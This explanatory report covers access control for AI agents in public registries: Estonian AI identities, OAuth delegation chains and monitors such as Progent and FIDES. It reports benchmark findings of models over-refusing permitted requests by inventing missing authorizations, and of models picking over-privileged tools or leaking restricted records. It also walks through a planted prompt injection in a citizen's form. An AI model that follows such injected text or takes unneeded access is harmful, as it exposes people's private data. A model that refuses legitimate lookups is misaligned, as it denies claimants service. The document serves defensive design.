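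Lowering the quota also reduces the exposure, but it soon blocks legitimate work. If the office normally handles 150 people a day, a quota of 200 leaves 50 lookups to spare. A patient thief could use those 50 every day without exceeding the quota or setting off an alarm, and would have the records of 4,150 people after 83 days. The registry would have a better chance of catching the theft if it compared the records the agent opened with the cases the office worked on, because the thief's lookups wouldn't match any case.

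The quota also has to apply to the office as a whole. If each copy of the agent has its own quota, an office that starts ten copies can open 2,000 records a day without anyone approving the increase.

### What agents and their limits get wrong

Most permissions in ordinary computing are far wider than their holders need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services in which accounts used 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which 99.8 percent had more access than they needed. Narrowing a permission takes work, and unused rights cause no trouble until someone misuses them.

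AI agents do not reliably make up for broad access by choosing the weaker tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents six tools for each task, three with ordinary rights and three with greater ones. Human reviewers had discarded any task that the ordinary tools could not complete. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of the 11 models still picked a more powerful tool in over 30 percent of cases. *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of 720 episodes, predicts that agents' needless access to private data increases as requests get vaguer. If so, telling an agent to "sort out this claim" would lead to more unnecessary lookups than asking it to confirm an address.

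Protective software between the agent and its tools removes much of the access the agent doesn't need. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five such defences on 97 everyday tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment to 1,200. The researchers checked whether each defence would allow that payment, and whether it would also allow calls the task did not need, such as redirecting another payment to a stranger. They weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible transfer. A defence's score is the weight of the unneeded calls it allowed divided by the total weight of the unneeded calls tested. If the test included one such read and one such transfer, a defence that allowed only the read would score 1/28, or about 4 percent.

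Four of the defences left 8 to 13 percent of the excess open. The fifth, the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, left 30 percent, though on a smaller set of calls. A simple list of permitted tools left 36 percent, and a list that also fixed the exact details of each call left 0.2 percent. In a registry, the first list corresponds to "may look up addresses" and the second to "may look up the address of person 1234", so most of the protection comes from controlling whose record the agent requests. However, Sharma and colleagues wrote the exact list from the benchmark's solutions. An office doesn't know every lookup in advance, but its case software records who the applicant is.

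The same tests measured how often defences refused calls that the task was entitled to make. The four defences that Sharma and colleagues could test in full refused between 9 and 42 percent of 1,432 such calls. The defence that left the least excess access open also refused the fewest legitimate calls, so strictness did not explain the difference.

Models also refuse wrongly when the access decision is left to them. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that were current in spring 2026 on 135 pairs of scenarios, in which the same request is authorized in one scenario and forbidden in the other. Without information about who was asking or what that person was allowed to do, the models carried out both requests in 55 percent of pairs. With that information they refused most forbidden requests, but they still failed on 37 percent of the authorized ones. When a model gave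 a reason, the most common was that the material was sensitive. Everything in a health registry is sensitive, so an agent with this habit would turn away many people with a valid claim. Newer models may do better, but a registry has no way to make an agent carry out a legitimate lookup, even though it can block a forbidden one.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI coding agents with network access, file access and system privileges restricted in line with common corporate policy. The restrictions lowered success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points and raised spending per task by 16 to 167 percent. The additional failures came mostly from agents that kept trying until time ran out or produced a wrong result, not from agents that stopped early. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible, and another 32 needed a new solution because the standard one no longer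 worked. Programming is very different from benefits work, so the percentages will not carry over, but an office should expect the same kinds of trouble. It can find many of the impossible tasks beforehand by running last year's cases through the new limits.

Narrow rules also need someone to maintain them. The sample server in HL7's US guide lists well over 100 different scopes, and a registry has to revise such a list whenever a law changes what a benefit depends on. The Dutch health services could not even keep track of which region a contact tracer worked in. Having a language model write a fresh permission for each task, instead of maintaining a list, has worked poorly in tests so far. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a test, AuthBench, in which leading models withheld access a task needed while granting access it did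 not. AC4A, one of the defences in *Ajar*, also has a language model write permissions for each task. Agents completed 39 to 51 percent of tasks with it and 86 percent without it.

When rules block legitimate work, people look for a way around them. If a field needed for a claim is available under the purpose "fraud investigation" but not under "child benefit", some officials will choose "fraud investigation", and an agent told to finish the claim may learn from the refusals to do the same. The office should therefore choose the purpose when it opens the case and keep the agent from changing it. Officials also need a quick way to report wrong refusals, or the easiest fix will be to give the agent broad access again.

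## How can a person authorise an agent without handing over their whole identity?

The limits in the previous section work best when the registry knows that a request comes from an agent. This is easy to arrange when an office runs the agent under its own account. But a citizen who brings an agent from a private company usually has only her own login to give it. The agent then has to log in as her to do anything for her, as Stan (2026) explains in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*. A mother who wants help with a child benefit claim would also give the agent access to her health records and tax file, and the power to change her registered address.

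### What the registry sees

When an agent logs in as the citizen, it impersonates her, and the registry sees only a person. In delegation, the agent acts for her under its own identity and with limited rights, so the registry can see both of them. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program can swap one token for another in either way. For delegation, the program sends the login service two tokens, one representing the mother and one representing the agent. The service returns a new token, which in simplified form might look like this:

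```
{
  "sub": "citizen 1234",
  "act": { "sub": "agent 77" },
  "aud": "population register",
  "scope": "read address",
  "exp": "14:15"
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the person for whom the request is made, and "act" identifies who is making it. The other fields limit the token to one register, one kind of lookup and 15 minutes. In impersonation, the login service omits the "act" field, so the register has no way to distinguish the token from one the mother obtained herself. The mother's own token can also contain a "may_act" field, which names the party allowed to act for her. The login service can check this field before it issues a new token, so that a company that has only obtained her token cannot appoint itself as her agent.

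The "act" line lets the register treat the agent differently from the mother. It can count the agent's lookups separately, stop it from making changes, or block it while the mother keeps using the portal. The line would also make access records, such as those in Estonia's data tracker, more useful to citizens. For example, the mother would see that agent 77 had read her tax file on a night when she had asked it only about child benefit.

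Naming the agent in a token does not limit the data it can reach. A token with an "act" line and all of the mother's rights would expose as much data as a shared password, although it would give investigators better logs. An impersonation token, which does not name the agent, could still be limited to one address. Governments therefore have to make the agent visible and also limit its rights, and giving agents an identity does only the first.

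### How Estonians already authorise each other

Estonia has long had a way to limit what one person may do online for another. Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explains in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that accountants file company taxes under their own identities, with rights the company has granted. In a company's bank account, one user may view, another may prepare payments, and only a board member may approve payments above a set amount. The menu for tax and customs reporting offers at least 191 separate permissions. Ilves points out that all of these arrangements are mandates, each linking the identifiers of two parties.

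The identifier is the eleven-digit personal code. Ilves describes it as an address and not a lock, because knowing someone's code is useless without their card and PINs. The 2021 photo theft showed that a public number is harmless only while every service that accepts it also checks the key linked to it. The same will be true of numbers for agents.

Estonia has been moving mandates into Pääsuke, a central system on the state portal eesti.ee. It exchanges data with other systems over X-tee, according to RIA's *Keskne volituste haldamise süsteem Pääsuke* (2026), and each connected institution defines the roles that its users can hand out. In February 2026 the only connected service was the portal's section for businesses, according to *Keskse volituste haldamise süsteemi Pääsuke jätkuarendus*, a legal opinion that a law firm wrote for the economy ministry (Ratnik, Kinkar and Roosve, 2026).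 The planned extension would let private individuals authorise each other, so that a parent could, for example, let a child see the parent's prescriptions. According to the portal's user guide, Eesti.ee's *Volituste juhend*, individuals can give and withdraw mandates there, turn down ones they have received, and pass a mandate on if its terms allow.

Under Estonian civil law, a person creates a mandate by declaring that she grants it, and Pääsuke only displays the result. In the legal opinion, Ratnik and colleagues conclude that the connected services cannot rely on what Pääsuke shows without making their own legal assessment, because RIA does not check whether a mandate is valid or what its limits are. A human official can make that assessment, at least in doubtful cases, but a register that answers an agent within milliseconds would have to treat the entry as proof. Estonia will probably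 have to change the law to make the entry count as proof, or each service will have to accept the risk of acting on a mandate that turns out to be void.

The opinion also allows RIA to remove a mandate itself only on grounds that it can fully establish and that end the mandate automatically, such as an expiry date or a withdrawal by the user. On that reasoning, RIA could not cancel an agent's mandate just because the agent's requests looked suspicious. It would need a separate power to block the agent.

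### The plan for AI ID codes

In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from the Eesti.ai advisory board to create digital identities for agents, or "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), an agent would receive limited powers, so that nobody has to give an assistant access to all their services and data. The owner could limit the agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a financial limit.

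Ilves describes an extension of Estonia's existing mandates to software, and rejects some foreign press reports that the country was about to give bots legal rights. In the design under discussion, a person requests one linked machine identity. Its number has the same format as a personal code but comes from a visibly different series, with a first digit of 9 as the working assumption. A separate register holds these numbers, each bound to its owner. Mandates attach to the machine identity, and the owner's agents act through it. Ilves stresses that the article is a personal account of a public discussion and does not speak for the government.

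An eleven-digit number for an agent would fit existing systems without a redesign, because registries, banks and pharmacies already file their records under such codes, and a table of mandates has two columns of them. A number starting with 9 would not match any living Estonian's code, because the first digit encodes sex and century of birth. However, a program that has not been updated may accept the number as an ordinary person's and give the agent whatever the service gives to people. Every service would therefore have to recognise the new series before the first code goes into use.

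Stan noted in June that the government had given no start date and no details on liability. The government did not immediately answer questions about how it would carry out the plan, according to Euractiv's *Estonia to give digital identities to AI agents*. It does not appear to have settled the start date or liability by early December 2026.

Liability is the harder of the two. According to an October 2025 EU discussion paper quoted by Euractiv, AI systems have no legal personality, so their actions must be attributed to a natural or legal person, although it is often unclear which one. Member states opposed new rules on this at the time. A code bound to an owner would give investigators a name, but it wouldn't settle who is liable if the agent files a false declaration because its software was faulty or someone had planted an instruction in a letter. For human representatives, Ratnik and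 colleagues place responsibility on whoever exceeds the limits of a mandate. If Estonia applied the same rule to agents, the citizen would be responsible for software she cannot inspect.

### Who checks the mandate

A mandate protects the citizen only if the service receiving it reads and enforces it. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate project on this problem, which runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with a budget of 1 million euros. The AI identity initiative covers how a person grants authority to an agent, while Reason Reserve covers how an institution verifies that authority, allows the right actions and can later establish what the agent did. The project is to analyse existing standards, write common requirements and test one complete service process.

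RIA asks services to distinguish between an agent that retrieves information, one that performs an action, and one that needs a person's approval or signature. Permission to retrieve information "should not automatically imply permission to perform an action". The mother's agent may need to read her registered address for the benefit claim, but it has no need to change the address. RIA adds that authority to carry out a task does not settle whether a person must still sign, which is more a question about human decisions than about identity.

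The project will probably produce a tested pilot and a set of rules, since a million euros over two years would not pay for changes to every public service. In October, almost six months after the start, RIA had not yet set a date for the planned market consultation. The split between two initiatives could also cause trouble. If the citizen's side offers "prepare a document" as a choice, that permission has to mean the same thing at the tax authority, the health portal and the population register. The 191 tax permissions suggest that each institution has already gone far in developing its own vocabulary.

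### One identity per owner or one per agent

The June announcement was ambiguous about the basic design. Stan understood it as one number for each agent, while Ilves describes one machine identity for each person. Ilves cites an argument for the second design from Taavi Kotka, another former government chief information officer. A person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on the same day, and registering each one would be tedious. It would also be unclear whether an agent remains the same agent after its maker replaces the model. With one identity per owner, the number stays the same when she changes software, and she can block all her agents at once.

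The drawback is that her agents become hard to tell apart. Suppose the mother uses one agent for her taxes and another for medical appointments. If both log in as the same machine identity and the mandates belong to that identity, the medical agent can use the tax mandate. An email from a fake clinic could then trick the medical agent into opening her tax file. The audit trail would show that one of her agents had opened the file, but not which, so she might have to switch off both.

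Separate identities avoid this, and the two designs can be combined. The owner could have one permanent code, and each run of an agent could receive a short-lived token that names the code, the agent and the single mandate it needs. Ilves's account allows this, because it links the machine identity to one or many agents and their delegations. The combined design also fits the argument from capability research that each application should have its own run and its own token. Registries would then have to record the more specific identifier as well as the code.

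### Who should vouch for the agent

The United States has started with the agents that organisations run themselves. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the standards agency NIST, proposes extending existing standards, including OAuth and its extensions, and SPIFFE, a system that gives each running program a cryptographic identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide.

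The initial project covers only agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later rounds might address public-facing or individual agents. So even if the project succeeds, it will help offices that run their own agents but at first do little for citizens who bring theirs. Booth and colleagues also leave basic questions open, such as how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task.

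NIST took comments until 2 April and received over 600 formal responses. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo was due to present the lessons at a conference on 10 November. The session announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still describes the demonstration project as "planned".

ATARC tells agencies that patching the old standards won't work. One of its complaints is that OAuth cannot distinguish an agent's actions from a human's in audit trails. That is true of many logins in use, but the "act" field has been available for this purpose since 2020. The complaint is stronger if it is about inconsistent use. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, that the existing specifications define no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across token types.

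ATARC recommends decentralised identifiers instead of OAuth-style logins. An agent's holder can prove control of such an identifier with a cryptographic key, without confirmation from a central authority. The agent would also carry verifiable credentials, which are signed certificates stating, for example, that it meets a federal security standard. The approach is most attractive where organisations have no common login service. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* argues that today's centralised platforms work well for tightly connected systems but give little support for lasting delegation and accountability across organisations. With decentralised identifiers, a Finnish registry could check a mandate signed by a German citizen for an agent made in France, without a single office vouching for all three.

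ATARC's design is less decentralised than the name suggests. It includes a federal registry of identifiers, a root certification authority and a central directory of agents, with individual agencies running their own registries and policy engines below them. Withdrawing a credential is also harder when a registry can verify it without contacting the issuer, because the registry must then check an up-to-date list of cancellations, which someone has to keep available. The approach would add little for domestic services in Estonia, where almost every office already uses the same codes and exchange layer.

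The choice of standard also seems to matter less than how carefully people install it. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. Over 40 percent offered tools with no authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers that the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw. New identifiers would not have helped operators who were not using the existing ones. This favours NIST's more modest plan for agents inside government, provided that the practice guide is specific enough to follow.

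The European Union has focused on a digital wallet for people. Ilves contrasts the credentials in a wallet with the Estonian code, an identifier that lets separate systems match records about the same person. A wallet could hold a signed statement that agent 77 may claim child benefit until Friday, but the agency would still need an identifier to find the right file.

So far the European wallet is for human use. According to RIA's *The APTITUDE project*, the pilot that Estonia joined in spring 2026 is testing travel documents, hotel check-ins and tickets, vehicle papers, and payments. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, finds that the EU's rules on identity, platforms and AI remain centred on human participation, and that agents are straining them. Estonia is preparing a bill to bring its law into line with the wallet rules (explanatory memorandum, *E-identimise ja e-tehingute usaldusteenuste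 seaduse, riigilõivuseaduse ja karistusseadustiku muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, 2026), while also developing the AI ID code. A service may soon have to accept both the wallet and the code, and would then need a rule for cases where they conflict.

### When the agent hands the task on

An agent often passes part of a task to other agents. The mother's assistant might use a specialised claims agent from another company, which in turn uses a third agent to check addresses. At each hop the rights have to shrink:

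| Holder | Whose records | What it may do | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Hers and her child's | Whatever the law allows her | No fixed end |
| Assistant | Hers and her child's | Read addresses and income, prepare the claim | 15:00 |
| Claims agent | Hers and her child's | Read addresses | 14:30 |
| Address agent | Her child's | Ask whether the child is registered at her address | 14:10 |

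An attacker who takes over the address agent learns at most one yes-or-no answer. If the assistant had passed along its own token unchanged, as is common, the attacker would also learn her income.

A token made under the OAuth standard can show the whole chain. The subject is still the mother, and the "act" field names the address agent. A second "act" field nested inside it names the claims agent, and a third inside that names the assistant. But Jones and colleagues treat the earlier actors as informational only. The register bases its decision on the subject, the current actor and the scope, and the standard does not specify how to verify that the rights shrank along the way. The login service that issues each token has to ensure this.

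Passing permission along a chain of agents can extend it beyond the time the person approved. Suppose every token lasts an hour from issue. If the assistant passes on its permission after 59 minutes, and the claims agent does the same with its own, the address agent's token expires 178 minutes after the mother's approval, almost three times as long as she agreed to. The service has to make each new token expire no later than the one before it.

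If the mother withdraws her permission at 14:05, the assistant's token must stop working, and so must the two tokens derived from it. The OAuth standard does not guarantee this, because cancelling a token may or may not cancel those exchanged from it, depending on the implementation. ATARC wants revocation to take effect instantly throughout the chain. In practice, either the register must check with the issuing service on every request, or the issuer must track which tokens came from which and send out cancellations. No method can recall data that an agent has already read.

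*Delegation Without Trust* tests a design that does all of this. A broker, a program between the agents and their tools, checks every request. At each handoff it issues a new token that is narrower than the last, short-lived and bound to the agent receiving it. Only that agent may pass it on. The broker also logs the chain, and when it revokes a token, every token derived from that one fails too. VotalAI, which built the broker, compared it with an ordinary setup in which agents share one broad token and the model decides what is allowed.

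In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over a subordinate agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could perform all 8,100 in the ordinary setup, and an average of 1.5 with the broker. That average mainly reflects how small the researchers made the tasks, because a token allows only the actions its task needs. In a registry, the number of actions open to an attacker would likewise depend on the task and not grow with the system. A deceived address agent could reach the same single answer whether the register held a thousand residents or a billion.

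The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, including attempts to remove limits from a token, to pass on a token that the agent did not hold, and to use a token whose parent had been revoked. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, as expected of any sound cryptographic signature. A check took about 2.6 microseconds and a token exchange 5.4, so neither needs to be left out for speed. In another test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity to the broker, so the broker depends on agents keeping their identity keys safe.

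VotalAI sells a product built on the same principles. Its test environment was entirely synthetic and used no live language model, so the test does not show whether agents can still finish their work with such narrow tokens. The separate DelegateGuard experiments, which did use live models, are more reassuring because the agents completed their legitimate tasks.

When one agent passes a person's request to another, models do not reliably apply that person's access limits on their own. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which an employee asks one agent a question, and that agent passes it to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. The specialist could check what the employee was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs with ten models from seven vendors. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the runs, and the models' failure rates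 ranged from 11 to 100 percent.

In the 30 runs about personnel matters, salaries never reached the employee, but performance ratings did in 21, and so did information about who was on a performance plan or watch list. Perhaps the models treated salary as confidential and judged the other data by how sensitive it sounded, without looking up the rule. The first agent relayed 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures.

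The failure is the confused deputy again, now between two agents. The same thing would happen if a municipal agent queried a health register's agent, because the health agent may be able to identify only the municipality as the requester.

When Ma and colleagues changed the workflow so that each request carried the employee's authenticated permissions, none of the 20 runs disclosed restricted data, and all 20 still produced an answer. They retested only one model, and 20 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in seven. The improvement is still very large, and it came from changing only the workflow. For a registry, the last agent's request in a chain should therefore carry the identity and limits of the person who started it, and the register should check them.

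### Children, dependent adults and people without a digital identity

A mandate normally comes from an adult who understands it and can sign it. Children cannot give one, so a parent's right to represent a child comes from custody law. Pääsuke would only display that right, using custody data from the population register. Where parents share custody, one of them may act alone in certain matters. Ratnik and colleagues conclude that RIA may assume the other parent agrees unless it knows of circumstances that suggest otherwise.

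That assumption is riskier with an agent. If the father in the earlier custody case still shares custody, his agent could request the child's registered address every night. Because the child lives with the mother, he would learn her hidden address within a day of a move. RIA would refuse only if it already knew of the danger. A register could instead withhold a protected address from every representative, human or software, and let an official decide on exceptions.

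The OAuth token format also fits poorly when a parent's agent acts for a child. The token names the child as the subject and the agent as the current actor. The parent appears in a nested "act" field, which the standard excludes from access decisions, even though the agent's access depends entirely on the parent's custody. The login service therefore has to check custody before it issues the token, and the token has to expire quickly because a court may change custody the next day.

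According to the opinion, RIA should not open a child's data at all to a parent with partial custody if it cannot establish the limits of that custody. The same applies to court-appointed guardians of children and of adults with limited legal capacity. Guardians have considerably narrower rights than parents. The law bars them from some transactions entirely, and many others require the court's prior consent. The population register generally shows that a guardianship exists, but the court order sets out its extent, so software cannot work out from the register alone what a guardian's agent may do. An official would have to read the order and enter its limits, or courts would have to start issuing those limits in machine-readable form.

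Estonian law also lacks a basis for some of this. An amendment that parliament passed in February 2026 covers mandates under civil law but not the data needed to manage parental representation and guardianship, so Ratnik and colleagues recommend an explicit legal ground. They also propose letting people list whose mandates they are willing to accept, which would need a new legal basis too. Without such a list, someone could misuse the system by naming a person as representative without asking them.

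According to Eesti.ee, RIA's support staff can enter a mandate in Pääsuke on behalf of people without a digital identity, based on submitted documents. A parent who cannot log in could authorise a daughter on paper, and the daughter could then use her own agent. Otherwise, she often borrows the parent's card and PINs, which impersonates the parent as fully as an agent using the parent's password would and leaves no trace that anyone else was involved.

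The paper route needs its own safeguards. A support worker who can enter mandates for any person has the kind of wide access that call-centre staff had in the Dutch health services, and a forged letter would produce an entry that looks exactly like a real one. RIA could post a confirmation to the person's registered address and wait a few days before activating the mandate. If a person has no one they trust enough to appoint, an official at a service counter has to do the lookup, and any agent that helps works under the limits of the official's case.

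## What can software enforce when the agent has been deceived?

Suppose a municipal office uses an AI agent to process changes of address. A separated father submits a form saying his child has moved in with him. The parents share custody, so the agent has to read the records of the child and both parents, update the child's address and write to each parent. The agent's access token is genuine, covers only this case and expires within the hour.

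The father has added three sentences, worded like office notes, to the box for further information. Two are instructions to email the case file to an outside address for archiving and to put the mother's current address, which she keeps secret from him, in his confirmation letter. The third is a false statement that the mother has agreed to the move. If the agent believes this text, limits on whose records it may open will not help, because the case does involve these three people. The office needs software that still restricts the agent after the text has misled it.

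### Asking the model to respect a permission list

The simplest defence is to tell the model who wrote each document and what the user may do, and to rely on it to refuse everything else. Some systems don't give the model even this information. SudoBench (Siu et al.) reviews the code of four related open-source programs that connect AI models to chat channels and tools. None of them gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions. Except for a few tools reserved for the owner, the model made every authorization decision from plain text alone.

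SudoBench tests models that do get this information. Its scenarios come in pairs, and in each pair one fact decides whether the request is permitted, such as whether a memo came from a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. A model scores only if it is right in both scenarios in a pair, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero. The results below are averages for ten models.

| What the model received | Right in both scenarios | Acted in both | Acted in neither |
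|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization information | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Each document's author, and whether the system had verified the author | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| A list of permissions | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% |
| Both, plus a check outside the model | 62.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

In the few remaining pairs, the model carried out the forbidden request but not the permitted one. The 5.8 percent score reflects chance, because the two scenarios were identical to the model without the information. Siu and colleagues calculated the last row from the runs in the row above it, assuming a check that blocks every forbidden call.

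The models refused 40 percent of forbidden requests without the information and 86 percent with both kinds of it. The share of permitted requests they completed stayed between 61 and 63 percent. The scenarios most like the father's form involve a document written by an unverified outsider. Even with both kinds of information, the models carried out about 8 percent of the requests in such documents.

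Models also made very different mistakes. GPT-5.4 and three Chinese models refused almost every forbidden request but completed only 33 to 61 percent of the permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79 percent of the permitted requests but refused only 32 percent of the forbidden ones. An office that relied on the model to enforce its access rules could therefore accidentally change those rules by switching suppliers.

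Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on permitted requests. In 22 percent, the model objected that the material was sensitive, and in 12 percent it claimed that an authorization was missing, though nothing it had received suggested this. Adding the permission list to the author labels mainly changed the type of error. Objections about sensitivity fell from 27 to 18 percent of failures, but claims of a missing authorization rose from 4 to 15 percent as models misread the list. Some failures occurred because the test stopped each run after five turns. Excluding those runs, models given both the labels and the list completed 66.7 percent of permitted requests.

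The father could also write a permission into his form. When Siu and colleagues put a false author label or a false permission in a document, the ten models they tested followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions.

The team repeated the test with 45 pairs of scenarios in a simulated hospital, the closest any of these experiments came to registry work. Given the information most relevant to each type of scenario, models handled both scenarios correctly in 39 percent of pairs where the user's own permission was in question, 57 percent where the question was who had written the document, and 64 percent where a trusted colleague's document might have gone beyond the listed permissions. In every condition, they acted in neither scenario in 35 to 42 percent of pairs. The problem therefore does not seem limited to the consulting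 firm in the main test, although no real records were at stake in the hospital.

A reference monitor can refuse a forbidden request even when the agent has been deceived, because the model's opinion has no effect on the monitor's decision. Security engineers traditionally require that every request pass through the monitor, that the program it restricts be unable to alter it, and that it be simple enough to examine thoroughly. A language model that polices itself meets none of these requirements. Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision should be made at each tool call, not when the agent receives its login. It is clear only at the call what the agent is attempting, on whose authority, and which content prompted it.

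Microsoft warned in July 2026 that relying on prompts instead of hard authorization limits leaves agents open to prompt injection. It also advises every downstream system to recheck the agent's role and scope on each call. The municipality's monitor and the population register should therefore both check the agent's requests, so that a fault in one check does not expose the records.

### Rules for tools and their details

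Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a monitor that compares each tool call with a list of rules. For the father's case, the rules could look like this:

```
allow read_record     when person in [child 1234, father 5678, mother 9012]
allow update_address  when person = child 1234
allow send_letter     when to in [father 5678, mother 9012]
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so the agent cannot email the case file. The agent receives a message explaining the refusal and can continue with the rest of the task. An office can also write permanent rules, such as a ban on all outside email, that override the rules for a single task.

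Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's instruction before the agent has read any outside text. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by exact calculation, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If not, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, someone or something has to approve it, so without approval the agent's permissions can only shrink. The father's text might persuade the drafting model to propose a rule allowing outside email, but the solver would classify that as an expansion, which needs approval.

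Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that is now the usual test for such defences. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and a messaging service, and contains 97 ordinary tasks. The attacks hide an instruction in something the agent reads during a task, such as an email or a bill. None of the four settings is a registry, though the bank includes tasks such as changing a customer's address.

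On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent while the agent remained about as useful. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Both tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and assumed a careless user who approves every expansion of the agent's permissions. The initial rules alone cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5 percent. Only 6 percent of the proposed changes to the rules were expansions, and when a person reviewed the rules and expansions, no attack succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

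The guarantee covers only what the rules express. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hand-written rules are prone to error, and that hostile text in a tool's result can lead the update step to loosen the rules. An office that approves expansions automatically would be exposed to this second problem. Progent also does not control the text the agent writes. The rules above let the agent write to the father, so they would let it put the mother's address in his letter. When Progent is installed as a separate proxy, it cannot check tools built into the agent, which violates the requirement that every request pass through the monitor.

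*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) builds its rules from a service's existing OAuth scopes instead of having a language model draft them. It ranks a scope as broader if it covers more functions. The agent submits a plan, and an optimisation program calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user approves any permission not yet granted, and MiniScope checks each call. The calculation adds at most 7 percent to the running time. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70 to 83 percent of cases and open models in 20 to 34 percent. The method also found six excessive grants in real connectors between AI assistants and online services.

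These tests used synthetic requests for ten common applications, such as Gmail and Google Drive. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked the user to confirm between 18 and 60 percent of the time, depending on the type of user. MiniScope's result also depends on a plan written by an agent that Zhu and colleagues say they do not trust. If the agent plans after reading the father's form, MiniScope will calculate the smallest permission needed to email the case file, and the official has to notice that the request makes no sense. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that when several sets of permissions would do, MiniScope chooses among them with a scoring formula, and its designers do not discuss whether the result is unique.

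MiniScope cannot be more precise than the scopes it starts from, and these usually cover a type of action rather than one letter to one person. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which derives permission for specific operations from the task. In tests on AgentDojo and one other agent platform, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. A registry can get much of this precision by writing the person's number into the token, as the case software did with macaroons.

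### Labels that follow the data

Neither kind of rule can stop the agent from copying the mother's address into a permitted letter, because neither tracks where the words came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks this by attaching two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it.

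When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. Suppose the office and the father may read his form, while only the office and the mother may read her address. Anyone allowed to read a letter based on both must appear on both lists, which leaves only the office:

{office, father} ∩ {office, mother} = {office}

FIDES would therefore refuse to send that letter to the father, even though he is an approved recipient. DelegateGuard suggests that this kind of reader tracking might reduce the leaks its own monitor missed. It works only if the register marks the address as secret. If the register labels a child's address as readable by both parents, and the child is registered at the mother's address, that address will pass every check.

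The trust label determines which actions the agent may take. Under the strictest rule, the agent may take a consequential action, such as changing a record, only if no untrusted text has influenced it. This would make most work impossible, because an agent that had read one letter from a stranger could do nothing important afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, which the agent can pass along without seeing its contents. If the agent needs to know something about the text, it asks a separate, quarantined model that has no tools. That model may have to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry a hidden instruction, so the office can decide to trust it for certain actions.

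On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. FIDES also completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, 52.5 percent against 98.8 percent in banking and 59 percent against 75 percent in the office suite. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a stronger OpenAI model, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent. Many of FIDES's failures were by design. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Processing a citizen's form is often a task of this kind, so an office would have to decide which answers on the form may trigger an action.

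Costa and colleagues applied an untrusted label to every field that AgentDojo's attacks use. This gives a clear baseline, but it fits the labels to the test's attacks. An office has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from, and it also needs to label the free-text fields in its own registers as untrusted.

AgentDojo is an imperfect benchmark. Costa and colleagues found that it counted some attacks as successful even though the policy had blocked them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the attack overwrote the bill that the agent was supposed to pay. No agent could have finished that task, so the benchmark can overstate how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness under attack.

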